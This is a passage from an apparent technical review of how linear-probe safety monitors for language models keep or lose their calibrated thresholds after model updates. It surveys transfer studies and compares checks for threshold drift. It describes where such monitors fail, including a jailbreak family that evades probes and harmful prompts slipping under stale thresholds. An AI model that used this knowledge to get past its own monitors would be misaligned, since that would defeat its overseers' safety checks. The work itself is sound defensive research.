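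Part of the mismatch comes from the probe's training data, whose benign examples included other Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, so the threshold was too low for real traffic. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still not exactly. An operator who sets a threshold on curated prompts may therefore have the wrong false-positive rate even before any update.

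A change in the mix of harmful prompts can affect detection just as strongly. With the ToxicChat threshold, the linear probe caught almost none of one jailbreak family on three of the four models, although its average detection rate over all twelve families was between 40% and 71%. If attackers switched to that family, the false-negative rate on those three models would approach 100%, even if the model, threshold and base rate stayed the same. The label-shift assumption would also fail, because the distribution of harmful prompts would have changed.

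Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, found a more extreme threshold failure with models that answer questions about videos. They used probes to predict whether the frames a model has seen so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question. They fitted a probe on 3,059 short stretches of video, 68.8% of which contained the evidence, and then applied it unchanged to a different benchmark where only 13.1% did. The video model was the same throughout.

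The probe kept much of its ranking ability on the new benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe fitted on that benchmark. But at the old threshold, it classified 99.3% of the new stretches as containing the evidence, so only 13.8% of its decisions were correct. Its average predicted probability was 94%, and its expected calibration error was 0.808.

A threshold chosen using the new benchmark's labels raised accuracy to 86.8%, and one chosen on eight labelled videos reached 86.5%. These figures make the repaired probe look better than it is, because most stretches lack the evidence and always answering "no evidence yet" would be right 86.9% of the time. The new threshold stopped the probe from marking nearly every stretch as having the evidence, but its decisions were still no more accurate than that constant answer.

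Both the videos and the base rate changed in this test. Ben-Ami and colleagues attribute the accuracy gained by a new threshold entirely to the base rate, because the gain appeared only on unbalanced sets. The base rate does determine how much a bad threshold reduces accuracy, but a change in base rate alone would not have changed the false-positive rate. Their figures imply that the probe gave false positives on about 99% of the stretches without the evidence. The rate was probably lower on the original videos, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.78, so the scores themselves probably rose.

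New inputs can also make a probe rank examples less accurately. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

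One reason is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier using the same kind of activations could identify a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could do well in training by recognising a dataset's format instead of the harm in a prompt. Part of the drop may be a threshold problem, because Fomin pooled scores from different probes, whose scales may not match. But if a probe relied on a dataset's format, a new threshold can't fix how it ranks prompts, and the probe needs new training data.

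## When a reported transfer success conceals a failed threshold

Researchers usually test whether a probe can be reused by running it on the fine-tuned model and comparing AUROC before and after fine-tuning. If AUROC hardly changes, they report that the probe transfers. A stable AUROC supports limited reuse, but it doesn't justify keeping the whole monitor, including its threshold, though a developer could easily read the report that way.

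### The step that fails

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The probe's AUROC on the updated model is about the same as on the old model.
2. So the probe still ranks prompts in about the same order.
3. So the probe still flags about the same prompts.
4. So the developer can go on using it.

The move from 3 to 4 is reasonable if the traffic hasn't changed. The move from 1 to 2 is roughly right, but AUROC averages over all benign prompts, while a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate depends only on the few that score highest.

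In the running example, suppose an update lifts the highest-scoring 2% of benign prompts above every harmful prompt and changes nothing else. AUROC falls only from 0.983 to about 0.969, because the other 98% of benign prompts rank the same as before relative to the harmful ones. But a new threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts must fall among the lifted ones, above every harmful prompt, so it catches none of the harmful prompts.

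Only the step from 2 to 3 fails outright. Even if the ranking is unchanged, the probe flags the same prompts only if scores near the threshold keep their old values. AUROC provides no evidence for this additional assumption. In the Mistral base-to-instruct update, AUROC fell by 0.006 while the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15%.

The argument works if step 3 is weakened to say that, when the ranking is preserved, *some* threshold flags about the same prompts as before. The developer can then keep the probe's weights, as long as someone resets the threshold on the new model. Reusing the probe is also reasonable when nobody applies a threshold, for example when an auditor sorts a fixed set of prompts by score and reads from the top.

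### What a limit on AUROC lets through

Duan's benchmark, published in June 2026, sets explicit criteria for a stale probe. A probe is eligible if its AUROC on the original model is at least 0.75. It has a "big drop" if an update lowers its AUROC by 0.05 or more, and an "operational failure" if its AUROC ends below 0.70. For an eligible probe, every operational failure is also a big drop, so the 0.05 limit alone decides which probes count as stale.

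Duan trained probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: whether a prompt is harmful, whether the stakes are high, whether the text contains personal information, and whether a model should refuse. Each property's probe was trained at six layers, once on each of five training samples. Testing these probes after each model update gave 2,520 cells, where a cell is one probe tested after one update.

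| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drop | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a quantised model) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning holds for any limit from 0.03 to 0.07. Across that range, fewer than 7% of the quantised cells had a big drop, compared with more than 35% of the cells for each kind of fine-tuning.

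The percentages are less general than they might seem from the total of 2,520 cells. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight combinations of model and training run, because Duan tested each LoRA fine-tune both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights, with nearly identical results. Results also varied greatly by property, with big drops in 57% of the personal information cells but only 8% of the refusal cells across all updates. The 43% failure rate therefore isn't a reliable estimate for another model or another kind of probe.

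In 42 cells, Duan also trained new probes on the updated activations, which recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC.

In the cells with a big drop, developers can see from the benchmark that something is wrong. A failed threshold could go unnoticed in the other 1,752 cells, including 98% of the quantised ones. Duan concludes that the probes in the quantised cells mostly survived, but that conclusion is about ranking, and nobody knows how many of those probes would still have flagged the intended share of benign prompts.

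Shire and Kim applied the same criteria to their 18 combinations of update and dataset. None was stale by these criteria, although the 1% threshold failed in 11 of them. The largest change in AUROC was 0.0058, about a ninth of the limit.

A shift of any size leaves AUROC unchanged if it moves every prompt's score equally, so it never reaches that limit. Some real losses of signal also stay within the limit. In the running example, if only the harmful scores fall, their mean can drop from 3 to 2.12 before AUROC falls by 0.05. By then, detection at the 1% threshold has fallen from 75% to 42%, and no new threshold with the same false-positive rate can restore it.

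Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B also passed, but by a smaller margin. After 25 steps on HH-harmless, the average AUROC of the five probes had fallen by as much as 0.047, and one probe's had fallen by 0.055, which exceeded the limit. Shire and Kim judged the average, whereas Duan judged each probe separately, so "none stale" partly reflects the averaging in this case.

Shire and Kim's fine-tunes also damaged ranking much less than Duan's did, with a median fall in AUROC of about 0.009 instead of 0.037. Shire and Kim can't explain the difference, since the models, training data and tasks all differ. Reading position may be part of it, because Duan's probes read the last token of the formatted prompt, and Shire and Kim also found that AUROC fell further there than when they averaged over the message.

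### More false alarms with a stable AUROC

A single study can contain both a successful transfer and a threshold problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026), Tsatsos trained probes on four base models using the 450 prompts of XSTest. He then applied each probe and its standardisation, unchanged, to the developer's instruct version of the base model and to a distilled version. DeepSeek had made the distilled version by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

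Tsatsos measured how far each successor's representation had moved by finding the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in both models and calculating the angle between the two directions.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: change in AUROC | Distilled: rotation | Instruct: change in AUROC | Instruct: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
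| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The rotations are large, but AUROC barely changed. Tsatsos also calculated how much class separation a probe should lose from rotation alone. If each class forms a round cloud of points, a probe at an angle θ to the new direction keeps cos θ of the separation, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation a newly trained probe achieved. Part of the rotation was therefore probably perpendicular to the probes' weight vectors, though the comparison rests on only four models.

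Tsatsos reports similar accuracy but does not claim to have proven equivalence. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes an accuracy loss as large as 0.045, and he notes that the real uncertainty is wider because the test rounds shared most of their training data. He also left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations were almost identical to the base models' in a preliminary run. Successful transfer to those models would have shown little about whether probes still work when activations change substantially.

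The threshold results come from OR-Bench, another set of prompts, which includes 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold, a score of zero, at which the estimated probability of harm is 50%. The same four probes flagged 29% to 42% of these benign prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

AUROC on OR-Bench barely reflected this. The metric, which compares the same benign prompts with 655 toxic ones, changed by between −0.015 and +0.042 on the distilled models. Tsatsos reports the later false-positive rates only as a range. But no probe had flagged more than 42% of the benign prompts on its base model, so the one that later reached 68% must have flagged at least 1.6 times as many as before.

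Here, false alarms rose at a fixed default threshold while AUROC stayed about the same, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger than any that Shire and Kim tested. Nobody had set that threshold to give a particular rate, so this isn't a case of a threshold missing its target. Tsatsos doesn't report how many toxic prompts the probes caught on the distilled models at that threshold, but if all scores rose, detection probably rose as well.

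The abstract concludes that a base-trained probe can be reused after distillation and instruction tuning in these model families. It reports that the probes flag 29% to 42% of alarming-sounding benign prompts on the base models, but it omits the higher range for the distilled models. A developer who read only the abstract would not learn that the probes flag more of these prompts after distillation.

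A threshold can also fail because the prompts change, which is easy to mistake for an effect of an update. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Each probe was run on its own base model, so an update didn't cause the drop. Tsatsos advises anyone deploying such a probe to recalibrate it and measure its false-positive rate on their own data. That advice is about new datasets, but the higher false-positive rates on the distilled models are a good reason to follow it after an update too.

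### Recall can fall further than AUROC

Some transfer studies also report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. This doesn't measure how well the old threshold works, but it can show losses that mostly disappear when AUROC averages over all false-positive rates.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested a harder kind of transfer, in which a probe moves between independently trained models. Such models can have activations of different lengths, so an ordinary probe often won't even run. Instead of the activations themselves, their probe reads how far a text's activations are from those of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. Each distance is an angle:

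distance = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) ),

where *u* joins the text's activations from all layers into one vector, and *v* does the same for an anchor. Every model gives one distance per anchor, so a probe trained on one model can run on any other.

In the safety test, each of six chat models answered prompts from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and the test measured how well the probes predicted those labels. The last column of the table gives the results for the probe that transferred best among the other models, chosen without labels from the target model.

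| Dataset | Measure | Probe trained on the same model | Transferred probe, average | Transferred probe, best source picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | AUROC | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| BeaverTails | Recall at 10% false positives | 82.0% | 55.4% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat | AUROC | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Toxic-chat | Recall at 10% false positives | 65.9% | 47.7% | 53.0% |

Bakker and Louizos summarise their results as the share of above-chance AUROC that a transferred probe keeps. With the best source, that share is 81% on BeaverTails and 90% on Toxic-chat. The same calculation for recall, where random scores would catch 10%, gives 74% and 77%. They acknowledge that recall is more fragile than AUROC, but their headline claim, that transferred probes keep at least 85% on average, is based on AUROC.

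Duan's figures show that AUROC can even put the losses in the wrong order. These are the median changes over all updates, with recall measured at new thresholds:

| Probe for | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
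| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

The personal-information probe lost six times as much AUROC as the high-stakes probe, but only about half as much recall at 1% false positives. It probably caught few cases at that strict threshold to begin with, so its recall had less room to fall. A developer who ranked these probes by AUROC loss would check the high-stakes probe third, even though its recall fell the most.

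### Portable scores still need a threshold

Bakker and Louizos describe their result as the reuse of a fixed decision rule, with no need for labelled data from the new model. This is true of the scores, but a monitor also needs a threshold to decide what to flag. Their recall figures use a threshold that gives exactly 10% false positives on the new model, and a developer needs examples known to be benign to find it.

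Stored benign prompts may not be enough to reset the threshold of a monitor that classifies the model's answers, though they make a reset easy for a prompt monitor. A benign prompt stays benign after an update, but the updated model writes new answers, and some may be unsafe where the old ones were safe. The developer would have to collect and label new answers, perhaps with another classifier, before setting the threshold.

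In the same study, Bakker and Louizos tested ordinary updates by fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests and measuring how the AUROC of old probes changed on XSTest. Ordinary probes lost between 0.048 and 0.098, while the anchored probes that read all layers lost between 0.001 and 0.042. The anchored probes preserved ranking better, but these results don't show whether an old threshold would still have flagged the intended share of prompts.

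The anchored design could plausibly also help with thresholds, because angles stay the same when all activations grow or shrink by the same factor. Counting flags at the old threshold in the same experiment would show how much of the drift the design removes.

A low AUROC can rule out a transferred probe, but a high one doesn't confirm that the old threshold still works. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes that predict whether a maths answer will be correct to OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B, AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, so no choice of threshold would have made the probes useful. Probes trained on that model reached about 0.79, which shows that the information was there but the transferred probes didn't detect it.

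### What transfer studies report

Other studies of probes on changed models use different measures, and several can't distinguish a failed threshold from a weaker signal. *Fighting the drift* (2026), an anonymous submission to ICLR, follows probes through the later training stages of two open models. At each stage, it compares the old probes with refitted ones, using AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate, and finds most of the gap between them after the supervised stage.

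In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) applied probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B to its instruct version and found lower accuracy at most layers. In *Monitoring emergent reward hacking during generation via internal activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) applied a monitor to fine-tuned models not used to train it and reported F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) at a threshold of 0.5.

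The table also includes two anonymous submissions described earlier. Shire and Kim's summaries are the source for those two and the three studies just named.

| Study | Change of model | Reported measures | Evidence about an old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Quantisation, LoRA, QLoRA | AUROC; recall at new 1% and 5% thresholds | None |
| Bakker and Louizos | Other models; LoRA and QLoRA | AUROC; recall at a new 10% threshold | None |
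| *Fighting the drift* | Later training stages | AUROC; recall at 1% false positives | None |
| Das and Fioretto | Base to instruct | Accuracy | Misses and false alarms combined |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | New fine-tunes | F1 at 0.5 | Misses and false alarms combined |
| Tsatsos | Base to instruct and distilled | AUROC; share flagged at the default threshold | False alarms on alarming-sounding prompts, with no target rate |
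| *Frozen input-harm probes under compression* | Compression | AUROC; share flagged and detection at a fixed threshold | Direct |
| *The base case* | Later training stages and fine-tunes | Ranking; false positives at an old 5% threshold | Direct |
| Shire and Kim | 16 public updates | AUROC; both rates at old 1% and 5% thresholds | Direct |

Accuracy and F1 change when scores drift past a fixed threshold, so they are more informative than AUROC here, but the direction of the change can be misleading. In the running example, suppose every score rises by 1, which raises the false positive rate from 1% to 9.2%. On a test set with equally many harmful and benign prompts, F1 improves from 0.85 to 0.93 because the extra detections outweigh the extra false alarms. If only 1% of prompts are harmful, the same shift cuts F1 from 0.55 to 0.17. A transfer study with a balanced test set could therefore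 report an improvement after an update that would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. *NeuroFilter*, by Das and Fioretto, reports lower accuracy after the update from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruct version, which Shire and Kim also tested. With Shire and Kim's probes, false positives rose 1.6-fold while AUROC went up slightly. The drop in *NeuroFilter* could come from shifted scores, a weaker signal or the different property its probes detect, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these. Das and Fioretto recommend retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after model updates, which would address the first two causes.

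Later papers also leave out measurement details when they cite a result. Tsatsos cites Shrivastava and Holtzman's *Linearly decoding refused knowledge in aligned language models* (2025) for the finding that probes trained on base models often transfer to the instruct versions. A developer who reads only that summary can't tell whether "transfer" refers to ranking, accuracy or decisions at an old threshold.

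### How often a success hides a failure

Among these studies, only Shire and Kim's data give a direct count of transfer successes with a failed threshold. All 18 of their combinations would pass as transfer successes under Duan's criteria, but the 1% threshold failed in 11 of them (61%). Their updates aren't a random sample, so this percentage can't be generalized to published transfer successes.

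The failure count depends heavily on which updates it includes. The threshold failed in eight of the nine combinations in the first phase, but in only three of the nine in the second, which followed a registered selection rule. The nine in the second phase aren't independent, since five of them are successive training steps of two models. Even if they were independent random draws, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate would run from about 7% to 70%.

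The number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. By Shire and Kim's figures, 12 of 18 cases would count as failures if the cutoff were a 1.5-fold change, and seven would if it were a threefold change. With a 5% target and the original definition, there were six failures.

To estimate how many published successes hide a failed threshold, someone would have to collect the claims, obtain the probes or their scores, and count flags at the old thresholds. Shire and Kim tested public models instead of published claims, and none of the three transfer studies attempted such a survey, so we can't estimate the percentage from this evidence.

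The studies in the table's "None" rows are also not necessarily wrong. Duan advises developers to recheck their probes after any fine-tuning and to spot-check them after quantisation, and Tsatsos advises recalibration. The mistake is more likely when a developer relies on a ranking result and keeps the old threshold.

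## Detecting the drift after an update

An operator can check whether an update has moved a probe's operating point by looking at live traffic, rerunning stored benign prompts, or rerunning prompts already labelled as harmful. Live traffic takes no extra work to collect, but a change in it can have several causes. Rerunning benign prompts shows whether the false alarm rate has changed, while measuring a rise in misses requires harmful prompts.

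### The share of traffic flagged

The simplest check is to compare the share of traffic flagged before and after a release, but changes in the traffic can also move that share. It's better to run the same sample of traffic through the old and new models, so that any difference in flags comes from the update. The operator still doesn't know which of the newly flagged prompts are harmful.

When harmful prompts are rare, this version detects extra false alarms well. In the running example, with a base rate of 0.1%, the probe flags 1.07% of traffic, and nearly all of those flags are false alarms. Catching every remaining harmful prompt would add only 0.025 percentage points, so if the flagged share doubles, false alarms must have risen.

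But the share of traffic flagged barely changes when the probe misses more. If detection falls from 75% to 37% and the false positive rate stays at 1%, that share falls only from 1.07% to 1.04%. A tiny drop in the false positive rate could cause the same change.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general limit of this kind in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. With labelled data from before a change and unlabelled data from after it, an operator can work out a classifier's new accuracy only by making assumptions about the change that are strong enough to determine how likely each label is for each input. In one of their examples, the same unlabelled data fit both a change in the mix of inputs and a change in the base rate, but the classifier's error differs between the two, so no method can be right in both cases.

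### Why similar activations are not reassuring

Another check on unlabelled prompts ignores the probe and compares the two models' activations. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* and *Y* hold the old and new activations for *n* prompts, one row per prompt. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the dot product for every pair of prompts, and

CKA = Tr(KHLH) / √(Tr(KHKH) × Tr(LHLH)), with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ.

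Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and multiplying by *H* subtracts the average activation. CKA is 1 if both models arrange the prompts the same way relative to each other. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that a high value shows similar geometry but doesn't show that the activations are the same.

CKA subtracts the average activation, which removes the kind of change that moved thresholds most in Shire and Kim's tests. If an update adds the same vector to every activation, CKA is exactly 1 even though every probe score may have moved. CKA also stays the same if all the activations rotate together. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) notes that most such rotations make activations unusable for a trained model that takes them as input, and the same is true for a frozen probe.

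Shire and Kim found that thresholds failed even when CKA was high. In the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest CKA at any layer was 0.993, but false positives more than tripled at the probe's layer. In the Mistral base-to-instruct update, where false positives rose from 1% to 15%, the lowest CKA was 0.918.

CKA can also be low when nothing important has changed. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a case where moving one example's activation cut the CKA between two otherwise identical sets of activations to almost zero, even though the classes remained just as separable.

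### Recounting flags on stored benign prompts

The most direct check for false alarms is to run the stored benign prompts through the updated model and count how many reach the old threshold. If 10 of 1,000 prompts reached it before the update and 30 do now, the false-positive rate has roughly tripled. This check needs no new labels, because the prompts are still benign, and it works for any score distribution.

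Comparing flag rates on benign prompts is unreliable in small samples because so few prompts are flagged. In a fresh sample of 1,000 benign prompts with a true flag rate of 1%, the expected count is 10 and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so counts from 4 to 16 are within normal variation. If the true rate doubles to 2%, an alarm set at 20 flags goes off only about half the time. At 3%, it goes off about 98% of the time. With 5,000 prompts, the expected count at 1% is 50 and the standard deviation is about 7, so a doubling to 100 is easy to detect.

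Rerunning the same prompts avoids some of this noise. If the model hasn't changed, the probe flags the same ten prompts again, apart from tiny differences between chips. An operator can therefore rerun the same prompts on a schedule to catch an unannounced update, with little risk of a false alarm.

Showing that the rate is below a limit takes more prompts than detecting a large rise. If *m* independent benign cases produce no flags, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below α when (1 − α)^m is at most 0.05, or

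m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

This gives 59 cases for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. At the same confidence, ten flags in a fresh sample of 1,000 prompts show only that the rate is below about 1.7%.

Gao uses this formula to decide whether there is enough data to set a threshold. In a test of agents using a customer-management website, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases, which were too few to set a usable threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than as a false-positive rate of zero, which would have looked like a success.

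### Estimating the rate from the mean and spread

The estimated-rate check, from Shire and Kim, uses all the stored benign scores instead of just the few near the threshold. It treats the scores as normally distributed and compares the shares that should lie above the threshold before and after the update:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the stored benign scores on the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those on the new model. Shire and Kim average this ratio over their five probes. The check raises an alarm if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5, the same limits that define a failed threshold.

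Suppose the benign mean in the running example falls from 0 to −0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 0.95. The threshold of 2.326 is now 2.76 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated false-positive rate is 0.29%. *G* is 0.29, and the check raises an alarm.

The formula is closely related to the two-moment model, but it predicts the rate on prompts that weren't used to calculate the mean and spread. It is also less noisy than a count. If the scores are normal, the rate estimated from 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 16%, compared with 31% for a count of ten flags. With 200 stored prompts, where a 1% threshold leaves only two flags to count, Shire and Kim found that the estimate ranked damaged cases above undamaged ones better than the recount did.

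Real scores aren't exactly normal, and the check is least reliable when scores fall. Shire and Kim tested this by adding artificial shifts to the updated scores. The check still flagged 95.1% of the damaged cases, but it cleared only 56.8% of the undamaged ones. At least 80% of its false alarms came from downward shifts, and the recount gave fewer false alarms on those shifts. If the estimated false-positive rate has halved, it is worth recounting before acting on the estimate.

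Splitting the stored prompts into smaller groups didn't improve the check. When Shire and Kim ranked the prompts by their old scores and ran the check separately on each fifth, it raised an alarm in all 603 trials with harmless updates. Below the top fifth, hardly any scores are near the threshold, so the ratio is meaningless.

### How the checks compare

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 layer cells, each of which is one layer in one of their nine first-phase combinations of update and dataset. A cell counts as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved. On average over the redraws, about 103 of the 156 cells were damaged.

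| Check | Prompts needed | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recount | Stored benign | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimated rate | Stored benign | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Stored benign | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | Stored benign | 47.9% | More than 89.8% |
| AUROC rule | Labelled harmful and benign | 1.9% | 100% |

The recount and the estimated rate perform about equally well. Shire and Kim give no confidence intervals, and layers of the same model aren't independent, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little. Neither check is perfect, partly because the stored prompts and the test prompts are different samples, and a cell with a true ratio near 2 can easily fall above the limit in one and below it in the other.

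The AUROC rule, which applies Duan's limits, flagged only two cells. It raised no false alarms but missed about 101 of the 103 damaged cells.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. It can detect any change in the distribution, including changes too small to matter at the threshold. With 1,000 normally distributed scores from each model and the usual 5% significance level, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations is enough to trigger it, though that shift raises a 1% false-positive rate to only 1.5%. With 5,000 scores from each, a shift that raises the rate to 1.2% is enough, so collecting more prompts makes these unwanted alarms more common.

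Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's error rate on new examples. The method sets a confidence level so that the share of old examples below it equals the classifier's known error rate, then uses the share of new examples below that level as the estimate. Shire and Kim adapted it to the probe's threshold. Their version ranked damaged cells above undamaged ones slightly better than the estimated rate did (AUROC 0.965 versus 0.952), but at the fixed limits it missed more than half of the damaged cells.

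How many alarms are correct also depends on how often updates cause damage. In Shire and Kim's second phase, the threshold failed in three of nine updates. With failures that frequent, about 80% of alarms from the recount or the estimated rate would be correct, but only 51% of those from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

Most of the estimated-rate check's errors came from a few updates. It flagged every damaged layer in both Mistral cells, but only about a third of the few damaged layers in the Qwen2.5 update. It also tends to understate some large changes. When Shire and Kim raised the limits for both damage and alarm to a fivefold change, the check flagged about 82% of the damaged cells and cleared 94% of the others.

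On the layers of the nine LoRA fine-tunes, the estimated-rate check flagged 95.9% of damaged cells, compared with 4.3% for the AUROC rule, and cleared 98.8% of undamaged ones. After the test prompts that also appeared in the HH-harmless training data were removed, the share of undamaged cells the check cleared in the safety runs fell to 78.4%, for unknown reasons.

All these comparisons are probably more informative about rising false-positive rates than falling ones, because no first-phase threshold failed open at the probe's chosen layer. An operator more worried about misses could raise the lower limit from 0.5 to 0.67, but this helped little. It added six alarms among the 156 cells, none on a damaged cell, and six among the LoRA cells, two on damaged cells.

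### Alarms per conversation

A rate that looks acceptable for single messages can be unacceptable for whole conversations. If a harmless conversation contains *n* messages and each has an independent probability *p* of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Gao calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per message becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten messages. A 1% rate becomes 18% over 20 messages, and if an update doubles the rate to 2%, a third of harmless 20-message conversations set off an alarm. These figures assume that false alarms are independent. Within a conversation they usually aren't, so the true figure may be lower, but it can't be lower than the per-message rate if every message has that rate.

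*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found this problem with probes meant to detect when an AI agent is about to leak information. The threshold triggered alarms on about 5% of control calls to the model, but a sizeable share of the episodes in which the agent refused had at least one alarm. Even when the threshold was set on whole training episodes, 29% of one model's test episodes with a refusal triggered an alarm.

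*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a similar result for a robot controller. The best probe ranked steps shortly before a failure above other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. On undisturbed runs, its warnings were active for only 2.6% of steps, but it issued 3.3 separate warnings per run.

These results affect how an operator should check for drift after an update, though none of them involves one. If reviewers handle whole conversations, the operator should also store the benign data as whole conversations and recount how many have at least one flag.

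Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set thresholds in this way. Their monitor checks an answer or conversation as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time a safety signal falls below a threshold. To keep the average false-alarm rate at or below ε, they choose the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where *k* is the number of safe sequences flagged out of *n*. With 1,000 safe sequences and a 1% limit, the threshold may flag nine of them, not ten. In tests on maths problems and harmful conversations, this method kept false alarms within the chosen limits.

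The guarantee requires the stored and new sequences to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In these experiments, the model didn't change between setting and testing the threshold. Shire and Kim point out that scores from before an update may not be exchangeable with those from after it, so an operator can't assume that the guarantee still holds after an update. The monitor doesn't show when the guarantee no longer holds, so the operator still needs to rerun stored data on the new model.

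### Misses that benign prompts cannot reveal

None of the benign-prompt checks can detect a change that affects only harmful scores. Suppose an update to the running example lowers the mean harmful score from 3 to 2.3 and leaves benign scores unchanged. The recount still gives 1% false positives, *G* is exactly 1, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test shows no difference. But the harmful mean is now just below the threshold of 2.326, so misses rise from 25% to 51%.

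AUROC falls by only 0.035, which is within the limit of 0.05, so the AUROC rule would not raise an alarm either.

In one of Gao's tests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 raised no false alarms at a threshold meant to allow 5%, but it also detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. A check on only benign cases would have missed this failure. The model was the same throughout, so an update didn't cause it.

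In the public updates that Shire and Kim measured, the detection rate fell by at most about five percentage points when the false-positive rate stayed within bounds. One update halved the detection rate, but recounting false positives would have revealed it because they fell sharply too. Operators should therefore treat a sharp fall in false positives as a warning that the probe may be missing more of what it should detect.

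### Measuring misses with labelled harmful prompts

An operator who has kept labelled harmful prompts can run them through the updated model and count how many the probe still flags. Anyone who can apply the AUROC rule already has these prompts.

A test set of 100 harmful prompts is enough to reveal a large drop in a probe's detection rate. If the true rate is 75%, a sample of that size measures it with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 9 points either side. A fall from 75% to 49% would be obvious, but a five-point fall would not. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side would take about 800 prompts. Using the same prompts before and after the update makes a change easier to detect, because most of them will usually get the same decision both times.

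Schirmer and colleagues also show how to set a threshold that limits misses instead of false alarms. They apply the same formula to labelled unsafe sequences and count the ones the monitor misses. With 100 of these sequences and a 25% limit, the monitor may miss at most 24. Lower limits on misses led to more false alarms. This guarantee also depends on exchangeable data, so the operator would need to score the unsafe sequences again after an update.

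### Canary prompts

Canary prompts are labelled harmful prompts that an operator keeps secret and reserves for checking new versions of a model. Grouping them by type of harm can reveal a drop in detection for one category that the overall rate would hide.

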